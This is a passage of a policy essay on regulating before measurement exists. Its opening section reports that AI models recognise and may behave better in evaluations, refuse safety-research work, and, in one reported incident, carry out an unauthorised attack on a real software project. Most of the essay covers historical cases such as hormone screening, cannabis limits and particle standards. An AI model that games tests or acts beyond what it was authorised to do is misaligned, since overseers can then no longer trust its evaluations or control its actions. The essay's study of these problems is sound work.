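Developers test whether a language model will misbehave by putting it in an invented situation, such as one where it controls a company's email and has a reason to blackmail someone. The model can often tell that the situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In October 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, and the model repeatedly remarked that they looked like tests. Anthropic withheld the full results, explaining that "we do not trust it to be representative" of what the model would do in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

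Six months later, Anthropic looked for cases where a model recognised a test without saying so. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, reports tests that examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests showed signs that the model had recognised a test, including some in which it wrote nothing about it.

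A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. For the Claude Mythos system card, researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with being tested or monitored, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* counts this among the card's most innovative work. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that the model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any suppression. Some of its good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test, but the size of the effect is less certain because suppressing a pattern inside a model may also change other things.

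The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) examined whether models asked to help with AI safety research would sabotage it. The team varied the purpose of the research, the type of task, how much freedom the model had, and whether it faced replacement. None of the models could reliably distinguish records of these staged tasks from real deployment data. Nexairi Mentis, summarising the results, reports no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, though two often refused safety-related work.

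That is better evidence than a clean result from an obvious test, but AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. AISI's methods could miss such a model.

Realistic tests carry their own danger. In a July 2026 test run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had a live internet connection and attacked a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examined why the model pursued an attack that nobody had authorised. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

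### Is the measurement of AI inherently unstable?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a policy essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco published in summer 2026, compares these problems directly with Volkswagen's. It starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are being measured begin to aim at the measure and lose sight of its purpose, as when schools teach to the test. At Volkswagen, somebody had to understand the test, write the software and get it to work. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI removes this human step, because test scores feed into the rewards on which developers train a model, and training finds whatever raises the score, including tricks that nobody intended. Better tests help for a while, but they argue that measurement remains "inherently unstable".

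They still want governments to measure, but with several separate measures in place of a single score, evaluators with different incentives, and regular independent reviews of whether each test still tracks the harm it stands for. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause and lapse unless someone showed that it still worked.

Developers normally test a model whose internal settings are fixed, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is happening. The model changes when developers train it further, and they decide what goes into that training. A regulator could require them to keep certain tests out of it. This would only partly solve the problem, because models also learn from published descriptions of tests and from practice tasks that resemble them.

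The emissions case is also evidence against "inherently". Manufacturers had adapted to the laboratory test for years, but regulators still recovered a useful measurement by testing cars on the road. The road test consists of ordinary driving on an unpredictable route, so the simplest way to pass is to build a car that is clean in ordinary driving, even though a car might detect the test from the instruments attached to its tailpipe. The annual review of the conformity factor, which was much like the reviews that Gasser and colleagues propose, also improved the rule.

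Copying this remedy for AI is difficult, mainly because the behaviour that worries regulators is rare. Any car emits NOx, so an inspector can borrow one and drive it for two hours. A model may handle millions of ordinary requests without a real opportunity to sabotage research or help build a weapon. Testers therefore have to stage the situation, and the model may recognise that it is staged. They also cannot safely make the situation real. AISI's test ended in an attack on a stranger's project, whereas a road test adds only a little pollution.

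Evaluation awareness also differs from Volkswagen's defeat device in its origin, because it can arise in training without anyone intending it, a distinction Gasser and colleagues make themselves. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the device on purpose, so investigators could find the code, prosecutors could charge the company, and mechanics could install a repair. With evaluation awareness, there may be no culprit and no separate software to remove. Training a model to stop mentioning tests might only make its awareness harder to see.

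The EPA defines a defeat device by its effect on emissions controls. A rule for AI could likewise forbid a large gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the cause. To enforce it, a regulator would have to measure behaviour in use. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring after release still lacked proven methods and even a common vocabulary.

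## What happens when a rule comes before its measurement?

A legislature can require a measurement that nobody yet knows how to make, as some AI laws arguably do. The consequences depend on what the law says to do in the meantime. The law may make everyone wait for the test, substitute an easier measurement, or spend the money anyway. It may also let the strictness of the rule depend on whatever instruments people develop later.

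### Thirty years of screening for hormone disruptors

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise interfere with hormones. In August 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which told the EPA to test all pesticide chemicals for oestrogen-like effects using "appropriate validated test systems". The law gave the agency until August 1999 to put a screening programme in place and until August 2000 to report on progress.

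The EPA formed an advisory committee, which widened the programme to include male hormones, the thyroid and effects on wildlife. Tier 1 would look for signs that a chemical interacts with a hormone system, and the slower, more expensive Tier 2 would establish whether the chemical does harm and at what dose. About 10,000 chemicals fell within the programme's scope.

In August 2000, the EPA reported to Congress that it had no adequately validated tests for endocrine disruptor screening. It still maintains that it met both deadlines. According to its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), implementation began with a notice published in 1998, and the law sets no deadline for completing it.

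The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1999, and in a 2001 settlement the agency promised to use its best efforts to validate the tests by specific dates. It finished between four and a half and six years late, according to a 2011 audit by the agency's inspector general, quoted by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2011). A manager told the auditors that programme staff had not understood how complex validation was, or how long it would take, until years after the settlement.

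In one of the hardest tests, laboratory staff mix a chemical with oestrogen receptors, the proteins that oestrogen attaches to, and measure how much radioactively labelled oestrogen it displaces. The test is hard because different laboratories have to prepare the receptors in the same way and get the same answer. In nine of its eleven progress reports on the test, the EPA pushed back the completion date, by four and a half years in total. It was the last Tier 1 test outstanding, and the EPA expected to finish validating it in March 2009.

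The finished set had eleven tests, six of them on live animals. The EPA issued its first orders on 29 October 2009, ten years after the deadline. Cowles and Dix (2015), in *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*, count 762 orders covering 67 chemicals. Of these orders, 525 went to makers of inert ingredients, such as solvents, and most of those companies chose to stop selling to the pesticide market. The EPA received data on only 52 chemicals.

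Validation explains the first decade but not what followed. In 2015 the EPA's scientists concluded that 18 of the 52 chemicals needed Tier 2 tests. By early 2021 the agency had ordered human health studies for two of them and wildlife studies for none. It had published a second list of 109 chemicals in 2013 but issued no orders for them, although Congress had directed it to issue 25 a year. These figures come from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). The 52 chemicals amounted to about 4% of the 1,315 pesticides then registered. The programme had $7.5 million that year and about four staff, and one employee said earlier leaders had told them to act as if it had lost its funding.

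The auditors also objected to how the agency had handled the results. It had published its criteria for interpreting Tier 1 data in 2011 and applied them in 2015. Managers then re-evaluated the data for the 17 chemicals that the scientists had recommended for wildlife testing, using a new approach that had not gone through public comment, and their draft concluded that no wildlife studies were needed. They did not re-evaluate the 35 chemicals that the scientists had not recommended for wildlife testing. The new approach may have been better science, but because managers applied it only to chemicals facing further tests, the re-evaluation could remove tests but not add any.

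People had some protection in the meantime. The EPA has other powers over pesticides, and of the 1,095 it reviewed between 1999 and 2009, it regulated 79 on the basis of hormonal effects. For years it has also required makers of new conventional pesticides to run a two-generation rat study, which it accepts as equivalent to Tier 2 for oestrogen and male hormones. When it announced its plan to rebuild the programme in 2023, the EPA said it had adequate data of this kind for 86 of 403 conventional pesticides.

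Farmworker and environmental groups sued EPA in December 2022, and the settlement became final on 12 December 2024. By then EPA had demanded data on 24 high-priority chemicals (EPA, 2025). The data are due in autumn 2028, and EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Data Call-In (DCI) Notices* shows that many companies asked for waivers. For the lower-priority groups, EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists one demand as of 31 March 2026, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl.

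The tests have improved. Computer models that combine results from many cell tests can now replace four of the eleven Tier 1 tests, and the EPA has run more than 1,800 chemicals through them. But nothing comparable exists for the thyroid. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024), former EPA staff expect thyroid effects to get less attention until someone develops the methods.

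### A blood limit for cannabis

A blood limit works reasonably well for drink-driving because the alcohol in a driver's blood roughly tracks their impairment. When Washington State voters legalised cannabis in November 2012, the same initiative made it an offence to drive with 5 nanograms of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, per millilitre of blood. Colorado adopted the same figure in 2013, but there it only allows a jury to infer impairment. Nevada and Ohio already had limits of 2 nanograms.

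The figure had some scientific support. In 2007 an international panel led by Franjo Grotenhermen proposed a limit of 7 to 10 nanograms in blood serum, or roughly half that in whole blood. The panel thought this would match the impairment of a driver with 0.05% alcohol.

Blood THC is an unreliable measure of impairment because THC dissolves in fat. It leaves the blood within minutes of smoking, as it moves into the brain and other tissues, and then seeps back out of body fat for days or weeks. Blood THC drops to about a fifth of its peak within half an hour, while driving may stay impaired for hours. A blood test can therefore miss an impaired driver or flag one who is no longer impaired.

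The 5-nanogram threshold for cannabis in the blood misses impaired drivers because the police need time to get a blood sample. Wood, Brooks-Russell and Drum studied Colorado cases in 2016 and found that the delay averaged more than two hours in cases of vehicular homicide and assault. They estimated that between 42% and 70% of drivers arrested with cannabis in their blood tested below the threshold, though many had probably been above it when stopped.

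The test can also catch sober people. In a 2013 study, Bergamaschi and colleagues kept 30 men who smoked cannabis every day in a closed research unit for up to 33 days. On admission, their blood contained between 0.3 and 6.3 nanograms of THC per millilitre, with a median of 1.4, and some still had traces after a month without smoking. Few such people would fail a test with a limit of 5, but more would fail at 2 and most would fail at zero. Lowering the limit to catch more impaired drivers convicts more sober ones, and no limit makes both errors small.

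Researchers looked for such a level anyway in two larger studies. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Logan, Kacinko and Beirness (2016) compared 602 drivers arrested with only THC in their blood with 349 people who had taken no drugs. The arrested drivers did worse on roadside sobriety tests, but those above 5 nanograms did much the same as those below. The researchers concluded that science could not support any fixed limit. Arrested drivers are a poor sample, though, since police had already judged them impaired. Marcotte and colleagues (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2022) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 191 regular users to smoke either cannabis or a placebo and testing them in a driving simulator. Those who had smoked THC drove worse on average for the first few hours, but their blood levels did not predict how badly they drove.

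NHTSA told Congress in 2017 that nobody could reliably equate a given drug concentration with a degree of impairment. Michigan passed a law in 2016 setting up a commission to study the question before the state chose a legal limit. In 2019, a few months after voters had legalised recreational cannabis, the commission advised against setting one.

Work on better tests mostly came after the laws. In 2017 two NIST chemists, Tara Lovestead and Thomas Bruno, published the first measurement of THC's vapour pressure, its tendency to evaporate, which matters for designing a breath test. THC barely evaporates, so it leaves the lungs in tiny droplets, in amounts of trillionths of a gram. In 2023 NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder reported a pilot study in which 18 people gave breath samples before smoking and about an hour afterwards. The two sets of readings overlapped so much that one sample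 could not show whether someone had smoked recently. The team then proposed taking two samples some time apart and looking for a fall in THC.

Even a perfect breath test would show recent use, not impairment. Gilman and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital tried to measure impairment more directly by shining near-infrared light through the forehead to track blood oxygen in the brain. In 169 cannabis users, their method agreed with the researchers' own clinical judgement of impairment about three-quarters of the time. As a research result, that is better than the blood limit, but the clinical judgement is also uncertain, and a court would want to know how uncertain.

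### Voting machines bought ahead of their standards

After the disputed count in Florida in 2000, when officials had to interpret half-punched ballot cards, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in October 2002. It provided about $3 billion over the next two years, including money to replace punch-card and lever machines. The law also required every polling place in a federal election to have at least one machine that disabled voters could use, starting in January 2006. It created the Election Assistance Commission to write new voluntary guidelines for voting machines, with technical help from a committee chaired by the director of NIST.

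States got the money before the guidelines were ready, so they bought equipment that laboratories had tested, at best, against standards written before the act. The commissioners should have been in place by February 2003 but took office that December, with $1.2 million for their first year. The committee delivered its draft guidelines in May 2005. The commission adopted them that December, less than three weeks before the states' deadline, and they took effect two years later. The commission certified its first voting system in February 2009.

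Many counties chose optical scanners, which read a paper ballot, and many others chose touchscreens that recorded votes only in electronic memory. The act required a "permanent paper record", but a machine could satisfy this by printing its own totals after the polls closed. If faulty software had recorded the votes wrongly, the printed totals would be wrong too.

Some of the touchscreens were used for only a few years. San Diego County bought about 10,200 for $31 million in time for the March 2004 primary. California banned the model weeks later, allowed it again for 2006, and in 2007 imposed restrictions that led the county to put the machines back in storage. In Sarasota County, Florida, about 18,000 ballots cast on touchscreens in 2006 showed no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. The legislature voted the next year to replace the touchscreens in 15 counties for about $28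 million. Virginia used its WINVote machines until 2015, when state security testers found that they could break in over the wireless connection using passwords such as "abcde".

Pennsylvania ordered its counties in 2018 to buy voting machines with paper records. A 2019 law let the state borrow up to $90 million to cover 60% of the cost, which implies a total of around $150 million. Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million two budget rounds later, and many states spent part of it on new machines.

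Not all of this was waste. Voting machines last perhaps ten to fifteen years, so Pennsylvania's were due for replacement anyway, though San Diego's and Florida's were not. In 2015 Lawrence Norden and Christopher Famighetti of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, put the cost of replacing the country's ageing machines at over $1 billion, but most of that would have been needed under any standard. The new equipment also achieved Congress's main aim of reducing lost votes. Charles Stewart, a political scientist at MIT, found that the share of ballots with no valid vote for president fell from about 1.9% in 2000 to 1.1% in 2004, which he estimated had saved a million votes.

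The early money could not buy a machine whose count anyone could check. In late 2006 NIST staff proposed that future systems be "software independent", meaning that an undetected software error could not cause an undetectable change in the result. In practice this requires a paper ballot that the voter can check. The commission adopted guidelines containing that requirement in February 2021, more than eighteen years after Congress passed the act.

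### A limit that moved with the laboratory

The Delaney clause, added to food law in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause sets no minimum dose. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could not approve even a colouring whose cancer risk the agency had estimated at one in 19 billion.

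Drugs for farm animals can leave traces in meat, so the clause applied to them too. In 1962 Congress made an exception, allowing a cancer-causing drug if an FDA-approved test method would find "no residue" of it in the meat, milk or eggs. The law set no numerical limit, so in practice the limit was the smallest amount the method could detect.

The exception was written with diethylstilbestrol (DES) in mind. DES is a synthetic oestrogen that makes cattle grow faster on less feed. The approved method, which used mice, could detect it only down to about 2 parts per billion. In the early 1970s, researchers gave cattle radioactively labelled DES and found traces in their livers well below that level, so a liver containing 1 part per billion would have passed the old method and failed the new one. By then doctors had also linked DES to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it during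 pregnancy. The FDA withdrew its approvals in 1972 and 1973, lost in court because it had not held a hearing, and banned the drug for livestock in 1979.

This system discouraged companies from developing better methods for measuring their own drugs, because a better method could make the drug illegal. In 1973, the FDA responded by proposing to decide how much risk was acceptable and derive from that how sensitive the method had to be. This became known as the sensitivity-of-method rule. That proposal set the acceptable risk at one extra cancer in 100 million people over a lifetime, and the 1977 version raised it to one in a million. A court sent the 1977 version back in 1978, and the FDA did not issue a lasting rule until December 1987.

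Suppose that rats given 0.1 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight every day develop 10% more cancers. The FDA assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, so a risk of one in a million, which is 100,000 times smaller, corresponds to a dose 100,000 times smaller, or 1 nanogram per kilogram a day. For a person weighing 60 kilograms, that is 60 nanograms a day. If this person eats 100 grams of liver a day, the liver may contain at most 0.6 nanograms per gram, or 0.6 parts per billion. The drug breaks down in the animal into several substances, and the laboratory usually measures only one of them, called the marker. If the marker makes up a quarter of the harmful residue, the manufacturer needs a method that can detect 0.15 parts per billion to get approval.

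The straight line from rats to people is a cautious assumption and may overstate the risk considerably. But unlike the old limit, it is open to argument, because the FDA has to publish the risk level, the dose calculation and the amount of liver. None of these changes when someone invents a better instrument.

In 1995 Justice Department lawyers advised that the statute's wording did not allow the FDA to call a residue "no residue" if the approved method could detect it, however small the risk. The FDA changed its definition to match in 2002. Any residue that the approved method can detect is now unlawful, and the method must be at least as sensitive as the risk calculation requires.

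The arrangement also depends on how well the marker tracks the harmful residue. In 2023 the FDA revoked the approved method for carbadox, an antibiotic for pigs, because nobody had established how the marker related to the cancer-causing residue. A clean result therefore gave no assurance that the meat was safe, and a THC reading has the same validity problem.

Until 1996, pesticides in processed food fell under the Delaney clause, a ban whose reach depended on what laboratories could detect. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the EPA could not make exceptions for tiny risks, and four years later Congress replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. It did so in the Food Quality Protection Act, which also ordered the hormone screening, a requirement that depended on tests nobody had.

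### Which of these could have been foreseen

The hormone-screening law made testing wait for validated methods and set no consequence for delay, so companies went on selling untested pesticides. By contrast, when the Sixth Circuit rejected the crash-test dummy, NHTSA had a rule it wanted to enforce and a court's list of defects to fix. The THC limits were based on the quantity that laboratories could already report, without first settling what to measure, so enforcement started at once and some of the errors fell on individual drivers. The voting act had a firm deadline for spending but a soft one for standards. The animal-drug exception had a method but no limit, so the instrument makers set one.

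Drafters could have foreseen three of the four gaps by going through the steps between a hazard and an enforceable limit. The voting act is the clearest case, because anyone could have compared the dates. Washington's voters could not easily have known how quickly THC leaves the blood, but the initiative's drafters could have, since researchers had described it in the early 1990s. Congress could have foreseen in 1996 that three years was too short to write and compare a whole set of new tests, but it could hardly have foreseen that the EPA would take thirteen years or neglect the programme once the tests existed. The moving limit was harder to foresee in 1962, when few people expected laboratory tests to become a thousand times more sensitive. Even so, a drafter who asked who would set the number, and when, might have noticed that nobody would.

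## Should a regulator wait until it can measure?

The hormone, cannabis and voting laws seem to show that when nobody can measure compliance, a legislature should pay for the measurement first and write the rule afterwards. But companies facing regulation have often given the same advice, and some of them hoped the rule would never be written.

### The case for waiting

A company that cannot test its own product cannot know whether it is breaking the law. In 1972 a car maker faced a penalty of up to $1,000 for each car that broke a federal safety standard, to a maximum of $400,000, and a court could stop it from selling the cars. The Sixth Circuit rejected the crash-test dummy partly because a manufacturer had no assurance that the government's test results would match its own.

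Such a rule is also hard to enforce, because the agency has to prove a violation and defendants will challenge the test, as they did with New Jersey's breath machines. If the agency then brings few cases, careful companies pay compliance costs that careless ones avoid.

Lawmakers who won't wait also tend to set legal limits on whatever laboratories can already measure, as Washington's voters did with THC in blood. Police and courts then build their procedures around the limit, and changing it takes another law.

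The fairness argument is mostly about penalties, so a regulator can address it by delaying the penalties but not the rule. Bad proxies are a harder problem, because a later start date doesn't improve a poor measure.

### The case against

More than 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress passed the 1966 safety act. Waiting for a perfect crash-test dummy before regulating would not have helped the people who died in the meantime.

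A regulator that waits for a measurement may not get one, because a crash dummy or a particle counter costs a lot to develop and has few buyers until a rule requires it. A binding deadline gives companies a reason to help develop the test, since they will have to pass it.

The companies may also control much of the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking. He later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, because the car makers who complained about the J963 dummy had an interest in delay but were right about the dummy, and a government laboratory agreed with them.

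### Judge Miller's way round

William Miller, the judge who dissented in part from the Sixth Circuit's ruling, thought the government could set the standard first and finish the test later. The 1966 act referred separately to safety standards and to methods of testing whether cars complied with them. It required only the standards to be "objective", which Miller took to mean measurable. He thought the standard was lawful because its 60 g limit on chest deceleration was measurable. In his view, the dummy was part of the testing methods, and NHTSA only had to publish the dummy's full specifications a reasonable time before the deadline.

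Miller accused the majority of inconsistency. The majority had treated the dummy as separate from the standard when it accepted that NHTSA could specify the dummy's design in blueprints, but it still held the dummy to the standard's requirement of objectivity.

The majority had also relied on Congress's rejection in 1966 of a proposal from the car makers' trade association. The proposal would have limited standards, and the methods of testing for compliance, to techniques that were available or soon could be at a reasonable cost. The majority took its rejection as a sign that the government could make companies develop new safety devices. Miller pointed out that Congress had rejected the words about testing methods too, and argued that the government could therefore also make companies help develop the test. He thought airbags and dummies would naturally improve together, since engineers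 had needed a more sophisticated dummy only once they started work on airbags.

Events partly support Miller's view. NHTSA had a workable specification two years before the 1975 deadline, based on a dummy designed by General Motors, one of the companies it regulated. But NHTSA produced that specification after losing in court. It had kept J963 since 1970 while promising something better, and might have continued to do so without the ruling. Miller's plan works only if someone enforces the "reasonable time" and outsiders can check an instrument that the industry helped design.

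### A limit on particles that few people were measuring

In July 1997 the EPA set the first national limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. The yearly average, taken over three years, could not exceed 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Few places had measured particles this small. *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards* (Esworthy, 2005) notes that many of the health studies behind the limit had used cruder measures that included larger particles.

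The government therefore issued the rule but delayed implementing it. The White House's *Implementation of Revised Air Quality Standards for Ozone and Particulate Matter* (1997) promised about 1,500 monitors, bought by the EPA, and three years of data before the agency decided which areas were violating the limit. The EPA would also finish a new review of the science by July 2002, before anyone had to install new controls. Because the Clean Air Act required the agency to classify every area within three years, before the data would be ready, the plan was to label areas "unclassifiable" in 1999. This label met the legal requirement without requiring anyone to act.

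After the EPA set the limits, Congress provided about $50 million a year for monitoring and more than doubled the agency's budget for particle research in the first year. Esworthy attributes the research money partly to the controversy over the limits, which more than 100 parties challenged in court. The Supreme Court decided the main questions in the EPA's favour in 2001.

The research began by rechecking the two studies that had mattered most. One had followed more than 550,000 people in 154 cities, and the other about 8,100 adults in six cities. Critics wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants privacy, so they gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which industry and the EPA fund jointly. In 2000, its team of 30 statisticians and epidemiologists reproduced both results and found that using different statistical models did not substantially change them.

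A different set of studies did contain an error. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the default settings of a popular statistics program had inflated their estimate of deaths from particle pollution. They had reported a 0.41% rise in daily deaths for every extra 10 micrograms, per cubic metre of air, of particles up to 10 micrometres across. The corrected figure was 0.27%. Researchers then reanalysed about 40 studies at the EPA's request, and the effects generally shrank but did not disappear. The agency's 2004 review found stronger evidence on lung cancer and on how particles harm the heart, and no clear level below which particles were safe.

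So the research reduced some estimates and strengthened the case for the rule. In 2006 the EPA lowered the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms and kept the yearly limit the same. It has since cut the yearly limit to 12 and, in 2024, to 9. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2024 cut in June 2026 and refused the Trump administration's request to strike it down, according to Vargas (2026), *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*.

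The Congressional Research Service's *Particulate Matter (PM2.5)* (2010) reports that the EPA's list of 39 areas failing the 1997 standard, home to almost 90 million people, took effect in April 2005. The Clean Air Act's normal timetable would have produced the list by 2000. States had until April 2010 to comply, and by that June, 19 of the 39 areas were meeting the standard.

The EPA had estimated that even partial compliance would prevent 3,300 to 15,600 early deaths a year. If the five-year delay postponed all of these benefits, it led to 16,500 to 78,000 early deaths. This probably overstates the effect of the missing monitors, because lawsuits also caused delay and other rules were already cutting pollution. But the government could have avoided much of the delay by building the monitoring network in the early 1990s, when it already suspected that small particles were the dangerous ones.

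### Regulating the treatment instead

The US Safe Drinking Water Act lets the EPA regulate contaminants that cannot practically be measured. The EPA normally sets a maximum level for each contaminant. If it finds that measuring one is not economically or technologically feasible, it can instead require a treatment technique, which is a prescribed way of treating the water.

Water treatment plants add polymers to make dirt clump together, and these can contain traces of acrylamide, a probable carcinogen. When the EPA regulated acrylamide in 1991, it had no suitable standard method for measuring it in drinking water, so it limited what plants could add. A plant that adds 1 milligram of polymer per litre may use polymer containing at most 0.05% acrylamide, and other combinations of dose and acrylamide content are allowed if they are equivalent. This limits the acrylamide added to 0.5 micrograms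 per litre of water. A plant can show that it complies by providing a certificate from its supplier and a record of the dose.

Parasites were harder to measure, and plants could not routinely count them in tap water. A 1989 rule still told plants that use rivers and lakes to remove or kill 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. Plants had to filter and disinfect the water, then check its cloudiness and disinfectant level. In 1993 another parasite, *Cryptosporidium*, which chlorine barely affects, got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee and made about 400,000 people ill, although the water had met the standards then in force. In 1998 the EPA tightened the limit on cloudiness for large plants and required them to remove 99% of *Cryptosporidium*.

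With a treatment technique, regulators rely on earlier experiments that measured how much of a contaminant the treatment removes, instead of measuring the contaminant at the tap. They can act early this way only if a treatment exists and someone has shown that it works. Even then, the rule may miss hazards that the experiments didn't cover.

### Counting plastic in California's water

In 2018 California passed a law that required a standard test for microplastics in drinking water but set no limit on them. Researchers had found these tiny fragments of plastic in drinking water in many places, but nobody knew how harmful they were. The law, described in *Addressing the environmental and health impacts of microplastics requires open collaboration*, required the State Water Board to define microplastics in drinking water by July 2020 and adopt a test method by July 2021. Four years of testing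 would follow, with public results and possibly a guidance level to help people interpret them.

To choose a method, researchers ran a study with 22 laboratories in six countries, which De Frond and colleagues reported in 2022. Each laboratory received three samples of clean water containing known numbers of plastic particles, along with decoys such as hair and bits of shell, and a blank sample with nothing added. Using microscopes, the laboratories found 76% of the particles on average. They found 92% of those larger than 20 micrometres and did much worse on smaller ones. With instruments that measure how a plastic absorbs or scatters light, they identified the type correctly more than 90% of the time.

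The blanks were more worrying, because laboratories found an average of 91 particles in them. The number varied widely, as plastic fibres and dust get into samples from clothing, air and equipment. A laboratory with that much contamination could not distinguish clean tap water from slightly polluted water, much as the scales in the car study could not distinguish a clean diesel from an empty tunnel.

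The board adopted the definition on time and the method in September 2022, fourteen months late. The hormone-screening programme, which also had a three-year deadline, took thirteen years to issue its first orders. California had an easier job, since it wanted to count one kind of thing, which many laboratories were already trying to do. The European Union's 2020 drinking-water directive also ordered a method, which was published in March 2024, according to *Representative Test Material for Validation of Density Separation*.

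Technical problems remained even after there was an official method. In most interlaboratory studies each laboratory gets its own sample, but it is hard to put the same particles into each one, so differences between samples look like differences between laboratories. Lenz, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Around Should Not Move Around*, propose fixing the particles in place so that laboratories can pass the same sample around, as the emissions researchers did with their Peugeot. *Laser microdissection pressure catapulting (LMPC)*, a paper on handling single particles, argues that laboratories also need certified reference materials, which have proved difficult to make.

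California's approach was reasonable because the harm was so uncertain in 2018. If microplastics turn out to be dangerous, the state will have a way to enforce a limit, but it will also have spent years measuring them in water without removing them.

### The same dispute about AI

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Several of the state's members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani, then at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors argued in an article that year that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

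Casper and colleagues replied that the evidence is biased in ways that make risks look smaller. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on unprecedented disasters until they happen. Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. That was a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong.

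The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the UK and the US had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks.

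They consider two objections. The first is the burden on developers, which they think is light because the largest companies have already promised to do much of what would be required. The second is that disclosure leads to stricter rules later. They answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people, which is a proper use of evidence.

Another risk is that a process rule produces paperwork without evidence. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 filled in the required certificates, sometimes without going aboard. Casper and colleagues hope to prevent this by having developers' documents published and letting courts compare them with those of competitors. That would expose a company that did nothing, but it would not help a court decide which of two risk assessments was better if neither was based on an agreed test.

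The other side has since moved closer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, counted modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. A month later, in *Science*, Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued that policy should be based on evidence and also help produce it faster. Their suggestions included testing before release, more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers. Several of these are also on Casper's list. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it limits what a model may do.

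The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may produce useless or harmful policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise. This is sensible, and it roughly describes the history of the particle limit. But the EPA had a legal duty to review its science every five years, and campaigners still had to sue to make it finish a review.

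Other work supports the worry about who supplies the evidence. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined policy reports by US state committees and found that industry carried disproportionate weight and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that public comments bring to federal regulators and discusses the danger of information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A regulator that waits for evidence without paying for any is likely to get most of it from companies.

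### When each course makes sense

Waiting is better when nobody knows what to measure, or when a wrong result could convict an innocent person. It is also easier to defend when the harm is uncertain, as with microplastics. In all these cases, the legislature should still set a deadline and a budget, and name someone accountable for meeting them.

When the harm is well established and only the instruments are missing, a regulator does better to set the limit at once and delay penalties until the test works. Fine particles fit this description, as did crash protection, where the injury limits made sense before anyone had a good enough dummy. The 1970 car limits fit less well, because a working test already existed and the EPA only had to improve it. If a treatment is known to work, the regulator can require it without waiting for a limit or a test.

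Dangerous abilities in AI models fit none of these descriptions well. The harm could be very large but has mostly not happened, researchers disagree about what to measure, and no treatment has a proven removal rate. These are reasons not to set a numerical limit now, but a regulator could still make developers report what they find, since the companies hold much of the information it would need to set one.

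## What are AI safety institutes asked to measure, and who pays?

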